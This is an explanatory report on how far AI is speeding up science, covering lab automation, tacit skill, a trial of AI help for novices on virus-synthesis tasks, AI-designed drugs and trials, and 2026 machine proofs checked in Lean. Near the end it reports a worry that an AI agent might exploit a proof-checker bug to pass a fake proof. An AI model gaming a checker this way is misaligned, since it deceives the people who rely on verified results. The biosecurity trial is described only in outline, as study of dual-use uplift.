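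Some laboratory work is difficult to automate. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal work is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Even a robot that handled mice perfectly would have to wait for them to age or for a tumour to grow.

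Unique instruments are another limit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point to facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider, which take years to build and are in demand from many competing groups. Better software can help decide who gets time and what they measure, but it can't run two experiments in the same slot. Adding capacity seems to help. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite a study that found that a large new research facility in Britain raised scientific output in the surrounding area.

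Physical steps can also become very cheap, as DNA sequencing has. But sequencing is the same procedure every time, and thousands of laboratories wanted it, so companies had good reason to build better machines. An apparatus that one group needs for one study has no such market. Tomašev and colleagues think scaling up AI-driven science may depend on custom-made robots. AI that can program these robots would remove only part of the cost.

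Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

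The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen AI users. The growing backlog may also partly reflect better ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for research funders is how to validate all the ideas AI is about to generate.

Estimates of the remaining gains depend on which tasks people count as information work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, in which case making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total time. The two-thirds that Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed also covers analysis, writing and approvals. Blekhman's figure suits a tool that only finds papers and suggests ideas, but it is too low for the systems of 2026,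 which also write code and analyse data.

### Skill that papers leave out

Laboratories can buy robots and instruments, but their staff also have tacit knowledge, which published information may not include even as it becomes easier to get. Polanyi's best-known example was riding a bicycle. He worked out that a cyclist stays upright by making the sharpness of each turn, for a given lean, inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but knowing this rule does not help anyone learn to ride.

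The sociologist Harry Collins later pointed out that this is true because of the limits of human reflexes. A person with a much faster brain could ride a bicycle by calculation, and a machine can. A robot may therefore be able to do a task from instructions alone, even when those instructions don't help a student.

Collins found a different problem in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None built a working laser from published articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Advice from someone who knew the literature but had never built one was not enough.

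The failed attempts lacked some simple information. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short, and a circuit diagram does not show the length of a wire. Anyone could have written this down, but the builders did not know at first that it mattered. Collins later distinguished this kind of knowledge, which people could state but have not, from bodily skills and from habits that a person picks up only by living in a community. Once somebody records the first kind, AI can spread it to everyone. Robots may need no equivalent of bodily skills, or may have to learn their own. Community habits, which include knowing whose results to trust, seem the hardest to obtain from data.

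In 2010 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied what happened to co-authors after 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close a co-author's subject was to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place. If bench skill passed mainly from person to person, those who had worked nearby should have been harmed most.

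The co-authors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas more than skilled laboratory help, which is relatively good news for anyone who hopes that AI can fill such gaps. An important limit of the evidence is that most of the people in the study were established scientists with their own laboratories, who no longer needed anyone to teach them techniques. A student who loses a supervisor might suffer quite differently.

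A later study by Azoulay and two colleagues found that outsiders published about 8% more in a star scientist's field after the star died. A scientist's death can set back the people around them but create opportunities for others, much as a fire can free a laboratory to move on from an old topic.

### A randomised trial of novices

Most evidence on how AI affects hands-on skill comes from biosecurity, where researchers worry that it could help untrained people do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google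 DeepMind and OpenAI.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before random assignment, in how to use language models. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

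| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Only nine people completed it, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. The 95% interval for the model group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

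The difference in cell culture just missed statistical significance in the full sample but reached it among regular attenders. People with AI also finished that task about six days earlier. The share of people who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

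Novices do far better with AI when the work stays on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts also tried. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 is only a rough guide to how much of AI's benefit is lost in laboratory work.

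The result surprised most experts and forecasters, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. AI had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The same writer warns that such trials measure the person as well as the model. For example, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph may be the easiest way to show an AI what has gone wrong.

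### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found a cause other than tacit knowledge, though many readers had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge is a barrier. One task began with choosing materials, which could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task, which made the hands-on part look very hard.

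But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models' advice was often wrong, so bad information caused a good part of the failure.

The hands-on barrier remains after the reanalysis. More than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed or ran out of time. These people were probably also more careful than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate overstates how well the others would have done with good advice. The trial therefore supports a smaller role for tacit skill than it first seemed to, but does not measure that role precisely.

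According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. The team expects that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Better advice could help more novices start lab work with the right plan, but the 2025 data cannot show how many of them would succeed. The data also do not show how much AI helps trained scientists, who already have the manual skill and whose speed matters most for discovery.

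### Can machines record the missing skill?

Cameras, sensors and robots could in principle capture much of what scientists never write down. The trial offers some indirect support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that people learn things by watching a procedure that text leaves out. However, participants who uploaded more images to the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

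Assistants that watch people work might do better, but scientists may not want them. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews and design sessions about AI help with physical tasks. Participants imagined voice systems, wall screens and robots that would watch them work and lend a hand. Most preferred an assistant that stays quiet until asked. Such an assistant would help beginners least, because they often don't notice their mistakes and so don't ask about them.

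Published papers contain the clearest images and the experiments that worked, so a model trained on them learns little about the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are common in everyday lab work. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 in which AI agents interpret raw results from 100 routine tasks.

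Robot logs avoid some of these difficulties. A robot can do only what its program specifies, so a procedure that works on a robot is written down to details such as the length of a wire or the speed of a stirrer. Another laboratory with the same machine can copy it in minutes, whereas an apprentice might need months to learn it. The log also records failures, which scientists seldom publish. But it covers only what the sensors measure, so if a procedure fails because of a bad batch of cells or a change in humidity, the log may not show why.

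Learning from such records is also slow when each result takes a long time to arrive. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that an AI system in biomedicine has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. A system that grows cells has to wait to see whether each batch survives, so it can't make a million mistakes in a day as a game-playing program can.

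A transfer experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would train a system on recordings from some laboratories, then measure whether people or robots in other laboratories succeed more often with its help than with written instructions and an ordinary language model. LabApprentice and the Ginkgo project show that software can run a bench that people have prepared for it, but neither tested whether recorded skill carries over to an unprepared bench.

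## Clinical trials and regulation: drugs designed with AI

Even a laboratory that software can run produces only drug candidates. To learn whether a candidate helps patients, a company has to run clinical trials, which take more time and money than all the earlier work. AI-designed drugs have been in trials since 2020, so there is some direct evidence of how much improvements in drug design help.

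### Time, cost and success in each phase

*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, by the trade group BIO (2021), has the most detailed figures on time and success, covering 2011 to 2020. The costs in the table come from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which used confidential data from ten drug companies. These costs are averages per drug entering each phase, in 2013 dollars. Inflation since then would add roughly 40%.

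| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that succeed | Cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| Official review | 1.3 years | 91% | |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% | |

A company therefore needs to start about 13 drugs in Phase I for each approval, and at these prices their trials cost about $1.2 billion in total. The times include planning and the gaps between trials, so Phase I averages more than two years even though the trial itself may take only months.

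Clinical trials have become longer. Their average length rose from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 to 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018, according to OpenAI. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* puts the increase over the past decade at more than a third. But the FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI.

### Faster discovery or fewer failures

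In some cases, AI has cut the time from an idea to a preclinical candidate from more than five years to between 12 and 18 months, according to *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair. The table compares a hypothetical cut in discovery time from five years to one, with trials and review still taking 10.5 years, to a rise in Phase II success from 29% to 40%. It leaves out the animal safety tests between discovery and trials.

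| | Years from idea to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs that enter Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Recent averages | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Discovery takes one year | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Both | 11.5 | 10.9 |

Faster discovery cuts the time it takes each drug to reach patients by four years, or 26%, but just as many drugs fail. A higher Phase II success rate doesn't make each drug faster to develop, but it produces 38% more approvals from the same number of Phase I trials and lowers trial spending per approval from about $1.2 billion to $1.0 billion.

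A team led by Andreas Bender and including Shaywitz found, in an August 2026 study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, that higher success rates in trials, especially around Phase II, would help most. A simple calculation with the averages above shows why. Each row gives the result of removing a fifth of the failures in one phase while leaving the other phases unchanged.

| A fifth fewer failures in | Success rate in that phase | Approvals per 100 drugs that enter Phase I | Trial spending per approval |
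|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% to 62% | 9.3 | −4% |
| Phase II | 29% to 43% | 11.7 | −20% |
| Phase III | 58% to 66% | 9.0 | −13% |

Phase II ranks first because it has the most failures to prevent. The ranking depends on what counts as an equal improvement. If any one of the three success rates rose by a fifth of its current value, approvals would rise by the same amount, but the improvement would save the most money in Phase III because companies have already spent so much on a drug by the time it fails there.

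Most AI work is still on finding molecules, an area where Shaywitz notes that labelled data are plentiful. Wu (2026) reports in *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* that fewer than 24% of AI drug discovery companies use AI to study human disease biology before trials begin. Drugs often fail in Phase II because the disease is poorly understood.

Better early choices seem to raise success rates. After AstraZeneca introduced stricter rules for choosing targets, molecules and patients, the share of its candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by the AI researcher Daphne Koller. One company's before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the diseases it worked on. But *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that, across the industry,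 drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the target. AI that helps companies judge such evidence could therefore matter more than AI that designs molecules.

### The 80 to 90% and the 40%

The most quoted figures on AI-designed drugs come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a Boston Consulting Group analysis. The analysts found success rates of 80 to 90% in Phase I, well above the industry average, and about 40% in Phase II, which they considered comparable to the average.

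These percentages are based on very few drugs. By the end of 2023, 24 had finished Phase I, of which 21 succeeded, and ten had finished Phase II, of which four succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for four out of ten runs from 12% to 74%, so the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from less than half the industry's 29% to about two and a half times that figure.

The sample also differs from the industry average in ways unrelated to AI. It includes existing drugs for which software suggested a new use, and these had often already passed safety tests. Success in Phase I depends partly on whether the company decides to continue. A large company may drop a safe drug for commercial reasons, while a start-up with two drugs and impatient investors has a strong incentive to keep going.

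Pearlman concludes that AI has made molecules more drug-like but has not yet made them more likely to work. This is plausible because Phase I mainly tests safety, but ten drugs are too few to establish it.

Later counts add little. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites one in which only eight of the AI drugs counted, or 6.8%, had completed Phase II. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials and sells data on them, reports evidence of higher success rates at small companies built around AI, but no effect yet on the industry's speed or efficiency.

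The trial results also lag well behind the technology. *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* points out that a company cannot change a drug's molecule once trials begin. The drugs that finished Phase II by 2023 were therefore designed with much older software than today's.

### Individual drugs

| Drug | Developer | Disease | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase I |
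| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Failed in Phase II |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped after Phase II |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed in an early trial |
| MDR-001 | MindRank | Obesity | Phase III in China since December 2025 |
| GB-0895 | Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Phase III |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Lung scarring | Phase III since July 2026 |

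In 2020, DSP-1181 became one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter a human trial. Its developers said discovery had taken less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. They dropped it in 2022 because it had not met their criteria in Phase I.

Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion's REC-994 proved safe, but the company found little evidence that it worked. Recursion shelved it and two other drugs in May 2025. According to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), Verge's software had identified VRG50635 as a candidate for ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. These failures show that AI has not removed the main risk, but they are not evidence that AI does worse, since conventional drugs often fail at these stages too.

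Rentosertib is the most informative success so far because Insilico used its software both to propose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021, about 18 months after starting the project.

In the Phase IIa trial, an early Phase II study, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to IntuitionLabs. Each group had only about 18 people, so the 95% confidence intervals for these changes were wide, at 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. The trial mainly tested safety,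 and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The result justified a larger trial but does not show that the drug works.

The larger trial began in July 2026 and will have 320 patients (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in September. If Phase III and the review take the average time, approval would come in early 2031, nearly 12 years after the project began, compared with 11.5 years in the worked example. Designing the drug with AI saved most of the discovery time, and trials account for nearly all of the remaining time.

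No regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug by July 2026, according to Wu, though this depends slightly on whether the definition includes new uses for existing drugs. In February 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. Baricitinib already had a safety record, so its developers could skip much of the usual testing.

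AI can also be part of the treatment. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) gives the example of a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, for which software chooses targets from each patient's tumour. In 2026 the vaccine's Phase III trial met its goal of delaying the cancer's return. The trial tested the method of designing the vaccine, so each new patient can receive a new molecule without a new trial. Few treatments can work this way, but this is one of the clearest cases in which software design leads directly to treatment.

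### More candidates, the same number of trials

In his October 2026 essay *The Fruits of AI Drug Abundance*, which Pearlman summarises, the biotech investor Bruce Booth warned that AI would make the industry's productivity worse before making it better. Small teams can now design molecules that once required a large research department, but their models work best on well-understood targets, so the new candidates cluster on the same few. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide on each of the top eight targets.

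These programmes compete for safety testing, manufacturing and above all patients. If 100 drugs for one target each reached a Phase III trial with 1,000 patients, their developers would need 100,000 volunteers. Many of the drugs would also arrive after doctors already had similar ones. Booth expects the crowding to get worse for three to five years. He accepts that patients may benefit, because the best of many competing drugs could be better than the only one developed, but investors as a group would earn less.

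Companies are crowding onto familiar targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) reports that the number of new targets companies test each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though early and mid-stage venture investment had tripled in a decade. Drugs designed with AI made up only a small share of those in trials by 2024, so AI cannot explain most of this fall. L.E.K. suggests that companies have become less willing to take risks. If so, AI that made unfamiliar targets less risky would reduce the crowding, but AI that only made molecules cheaper would add to it.

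### Biological waiting and administrative waiting

Each patient in the rentosertib Phase IIa trial took the drug for 12 weeks. Insilico started treating patients in mid-2023 and announced the first results in November 2024, about 17 months later. Phase III began 20 months after that. Waiting to see whether the disease responded to the drug took only a small part of that time, and the rest went on recruiting patients, analysing results and preparing the next trial.

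| Part of a trial | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | Contracts, ethics approval, preparing each hospital | Standard contracts, one ethics review for all sites |
| Recruiting | Number of eligible patients and hospitals | More sites, better use of medical records |
| Treatment and follow-up | How fast the disease progresses and the drug acts | Earlier signs that predict the outcome |
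| Between phases | Analysis, fundraising, production | Preparing the next phase before results arrive |
| Official review | Staff and legal deadlines | More reviewers, reviewing data as they come in |

Money can shorten even some of the follow-up. Many trials end once a set number of events, such as deaths or infections, has occurred. If D is that number, N is the number of patients and h is the share who have an event each year, then

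years of follow-up ≈ D / (N × h)

If 10% of patients die each year, a trial that needs 300 deaths takes about three years with 1,000 patients and about one year with 3,000. A larger trial shows a benefit sooner only if the drug acts quickly, so it would not help when a treatment takes two years to slow a disease.

Asimov Press argues that institutions and rules slow trials more than a lack of intelligence does. Shaywitz gives more weight to biology as a cause of delay, though he expects AI to help with finding patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will handle the statistics and paperwork but not the work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. That work includes negotiating with hospitals, monitoring their data and getting patients to agree to take part.

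### Earlier signs of success

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size in place of survival. A reliable one could save years, but researchers need many trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome to show that it is reliable. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, recalls that the company wanted a lot of validation before it would stop a project because of one. Regulators require even more before they accept a surrogate in place of the real outcome.

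In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of the drugs against a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. AI can find many new patterns that predict how patients will do, and each could mislead doctors in the same way until it is tested in a trial.

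### How the length of trials steers research

Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials start, so each extra year of testing leaves them one year less to sell the drug under patent. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined the effect on cancer research. They describe a trial in advanced prostate cancer that took three years and one in early prostate cancer that took 18, because patients with early cancer live much longer.

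Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found less research on cancer patients who survive longer, and the pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Long trials might discourage companies, but companies might also see less need for drugs when patients already do well, or early cancers might be harder to treat. Blood cancers help to separate these explanations. Regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints for them, so trials can be short even when patients survive for years, and the study did not find the same shortage of research on them. It estimates that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because companies underinvested in research that required long trials.

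Faster discovery does little to correct the bias toward short trials, because it mostly saves time before the company files its patent. AI could even strengthen the bias if companies use the extra drug candidates for diseases with short trials. Possible remedies that Budish and colleagues consider include better surrogate endpoints, public subsidies and patents that run from the date of approval.

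### What Covid-19 vaccines compressed

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January, gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March and received emergency authorisation on 18 December. The design took about three days and the remaining steps took 11 months. Developing a new vaccine usually takes many years.

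Companies overlapped the trial phases and built factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the US government provided more than $10 billion to cover the risk. Regulators examined data as they arrived. The trials were also quick because the virus was spreading widely. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people from late July and had recorded 170 cases of Covid-19 by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group. In the formula for follow-up time, both N and h were very large. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug can spend heavily to raise N, but it cannot raise h in the same way.

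Moderna could design its vaccine in days partly because of earlier research. Scientists had worked for years on messenger RNA vaccines and had learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. The target was therefore already well understood, which is rarely true for common chronic diseases.

The speed had drawbacks. Governments paid for vaccines that failed. When regulators authorised the vaccines, the main trials had followed people for a median of only about two months. Many volunteers in the placebo groups then got vaccinated, which ended the comparison. Rare side effects, such as heart inflammation in young men, became clear only after millions of doses. A slower programme might not have found these either. A trial in which 20,000 people take a vaccine will usually miss any effect rarer than about one in 7,000, and ordinary Phase III trials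 are far smaller.

Covid-19 treatment trials showed how much administrative work can be cut when people agree on priorities. Britain's RECOVERY trial went from a draft plan to its first patient in nine days. By June 2020, after about three months, it had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. Elsewhere, hospitals ran thousands of small, uncoordinated studies. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, found that only about 5% of the treatment groups they examined belonged to randomised trials large enough to give a clear answer. Much trial capacity can therefore go to waste even when patients and money are plentiful.

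### Faster rules and their risks

Regulators introduced several changes in 2025 and 2026:

- In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out required animal tests for some drugs, starting with antibodies, in favour of computer models and human tissue.
- In June 2025 it announced vouchers that cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two.
- In September 2025 China's regulator opened a channel that decides on some applications for trials within 30 working days.
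- In November 2025 FDA leaders proposed a pathway for treatments tailored to very small numbers of patients, based on a plausible biological mechanism. It followed the case of a baby who received a gene-editing treatment that doctors had designed for him in six months.

The FDA's June 2026 draft on single-trial approvals would go further by changing how much evidence companies usually need.

Most of these changes save only months. Even an instant review would take only about a tenth off the average 10.5 years. Accepting one Phase III trial instead of two costs less and requires fewer patients, but it often saves little time because companies tend to run both trials at once. The pathway for tailored treatments could matter more for drugs designed with AI, because it lets developers reuse evidence about a method, as Moderna and Merck do with their vaccine.

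People die when drugs that work are delayed. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, review times fell sharply. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cut short no more than about 56,000 years of life, even if faster review caused all of that harm.

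That is good evidence for hiring reviewers, but much weaker evidence for accepting smaller or fewer trials, because the law did not lower the standard of proof. In 2017 the FDA described 22 cases in which a Phase III trial contradicted promising Phase II results. The drug was ineffective in 14 of them, unsafe in one and both in seven. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 on limited evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June after trials found no benefit.

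Animal tests are harder to defend in their present form. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. The case supports developing tests based on human tissue, and being very cautious in Phase I until those tests have a track record.

The right standard of proof also depends on how likely the candidate drugs are to work. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of passing a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that doesn't. The table shows how often a drug that passes actually works.

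| Share of tested drugs that work | After one successful trial | After two successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 65% | 98.6% |

If AI helps companies choose better targets, more of the drugs in trials will work, and a single trial will usually be enough to identify them. If AI mainly adds weak candidates, about a third of the drugs that pass one trial could be ineffective. The FDA's draft partly guards against this by also requiring confirmatory evidence, but how much this helps depends on how well that evidence predicts results in patients.

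## Mathematics and computer science: research without physical experiments

A drug trial needs patients and years of follow-up, but a mathematician with a computer can find and check a proof without running any experiment. If physical steps hold discovery back, mathematics and theoretical computer science should speed up first and most as AI improves, and this happened in 2026.

### The results of 2026

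In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number of pairs to grow barely faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

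Ten more results followed in August, in subjects from coding theory to cryptography. Finding all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computing, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. DeBardeleben reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it. OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

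On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether AI would need several more years.

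Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of calculation. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is still fairly easy to calculate for large matrices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

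### Measuring the pace

Famous problems are a poor measure of speed because nobody hears about the failures. A public table of network records is more systematic. In the *degree–diameter problem*, the aim is to find the network with the most points in which each point has at most a set number of links (the degree) and any two points are at most a set number of steps apart (the diameter). With three links per point and two steps, the limit is 1 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 10 points, and a known network reaches it. For most larger cases, nobody knows the largest possible network.

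The table covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements across 80 of them in 2026, up to 7 October. Recorded updates rose abruptly, but the data for earlier years are incomplete, so the true size of the rise is uncertain. The timing fits the arrival of capable AI systems but does not prove that they caused the rise.

In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

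This works out at one family of results for every 11 problems, which is close to the drug industry's rate of one approval for every 13 drugs that enter human trials. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that mathematics sped up because failures took few resources, not because the model was nearly always right. A failed proof takes some computing time, while each drug that enters trials costs more than $90 million on average, and its developers may wait years to learn that it does not work.

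### Why checking is so quick

A computer can test a new network by counting the steps between every pair of points. The result can go straight into the next round of the search, without a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used loops like this before 2026. In both, a language model wrote programs and an automatic test scored them.

Proofs are harder to check because mathematicians write them in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A *formal proof* includes every step, so a computer can check it down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

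Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted all of it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Compiling the code took longer, but volunteers certified the proof the day after its release.

Scannell and Bosley judge drug tests by their predictive validity. A proof checker's predictive validity is close to 1, so mathematics could make full use of candidate proofs that AI can generate easily, in a way that drug companies with weak tests could not with drug candidates.

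The check is only as good as the statement it applies to. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers confirmed four points:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
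- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Such care is not yet routine. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, fewer than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, and three of those without it were retracted because of a sign error. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post adds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

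The checkers can also have bugs, and AI became good at finding them in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. This program accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

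### The queue after the proof

Once a result exists, someone may still have to formalise it, review it, assign credit and work out what it means. AI is speeding up some of these jobs too, so not all of them have become bottlenecks.

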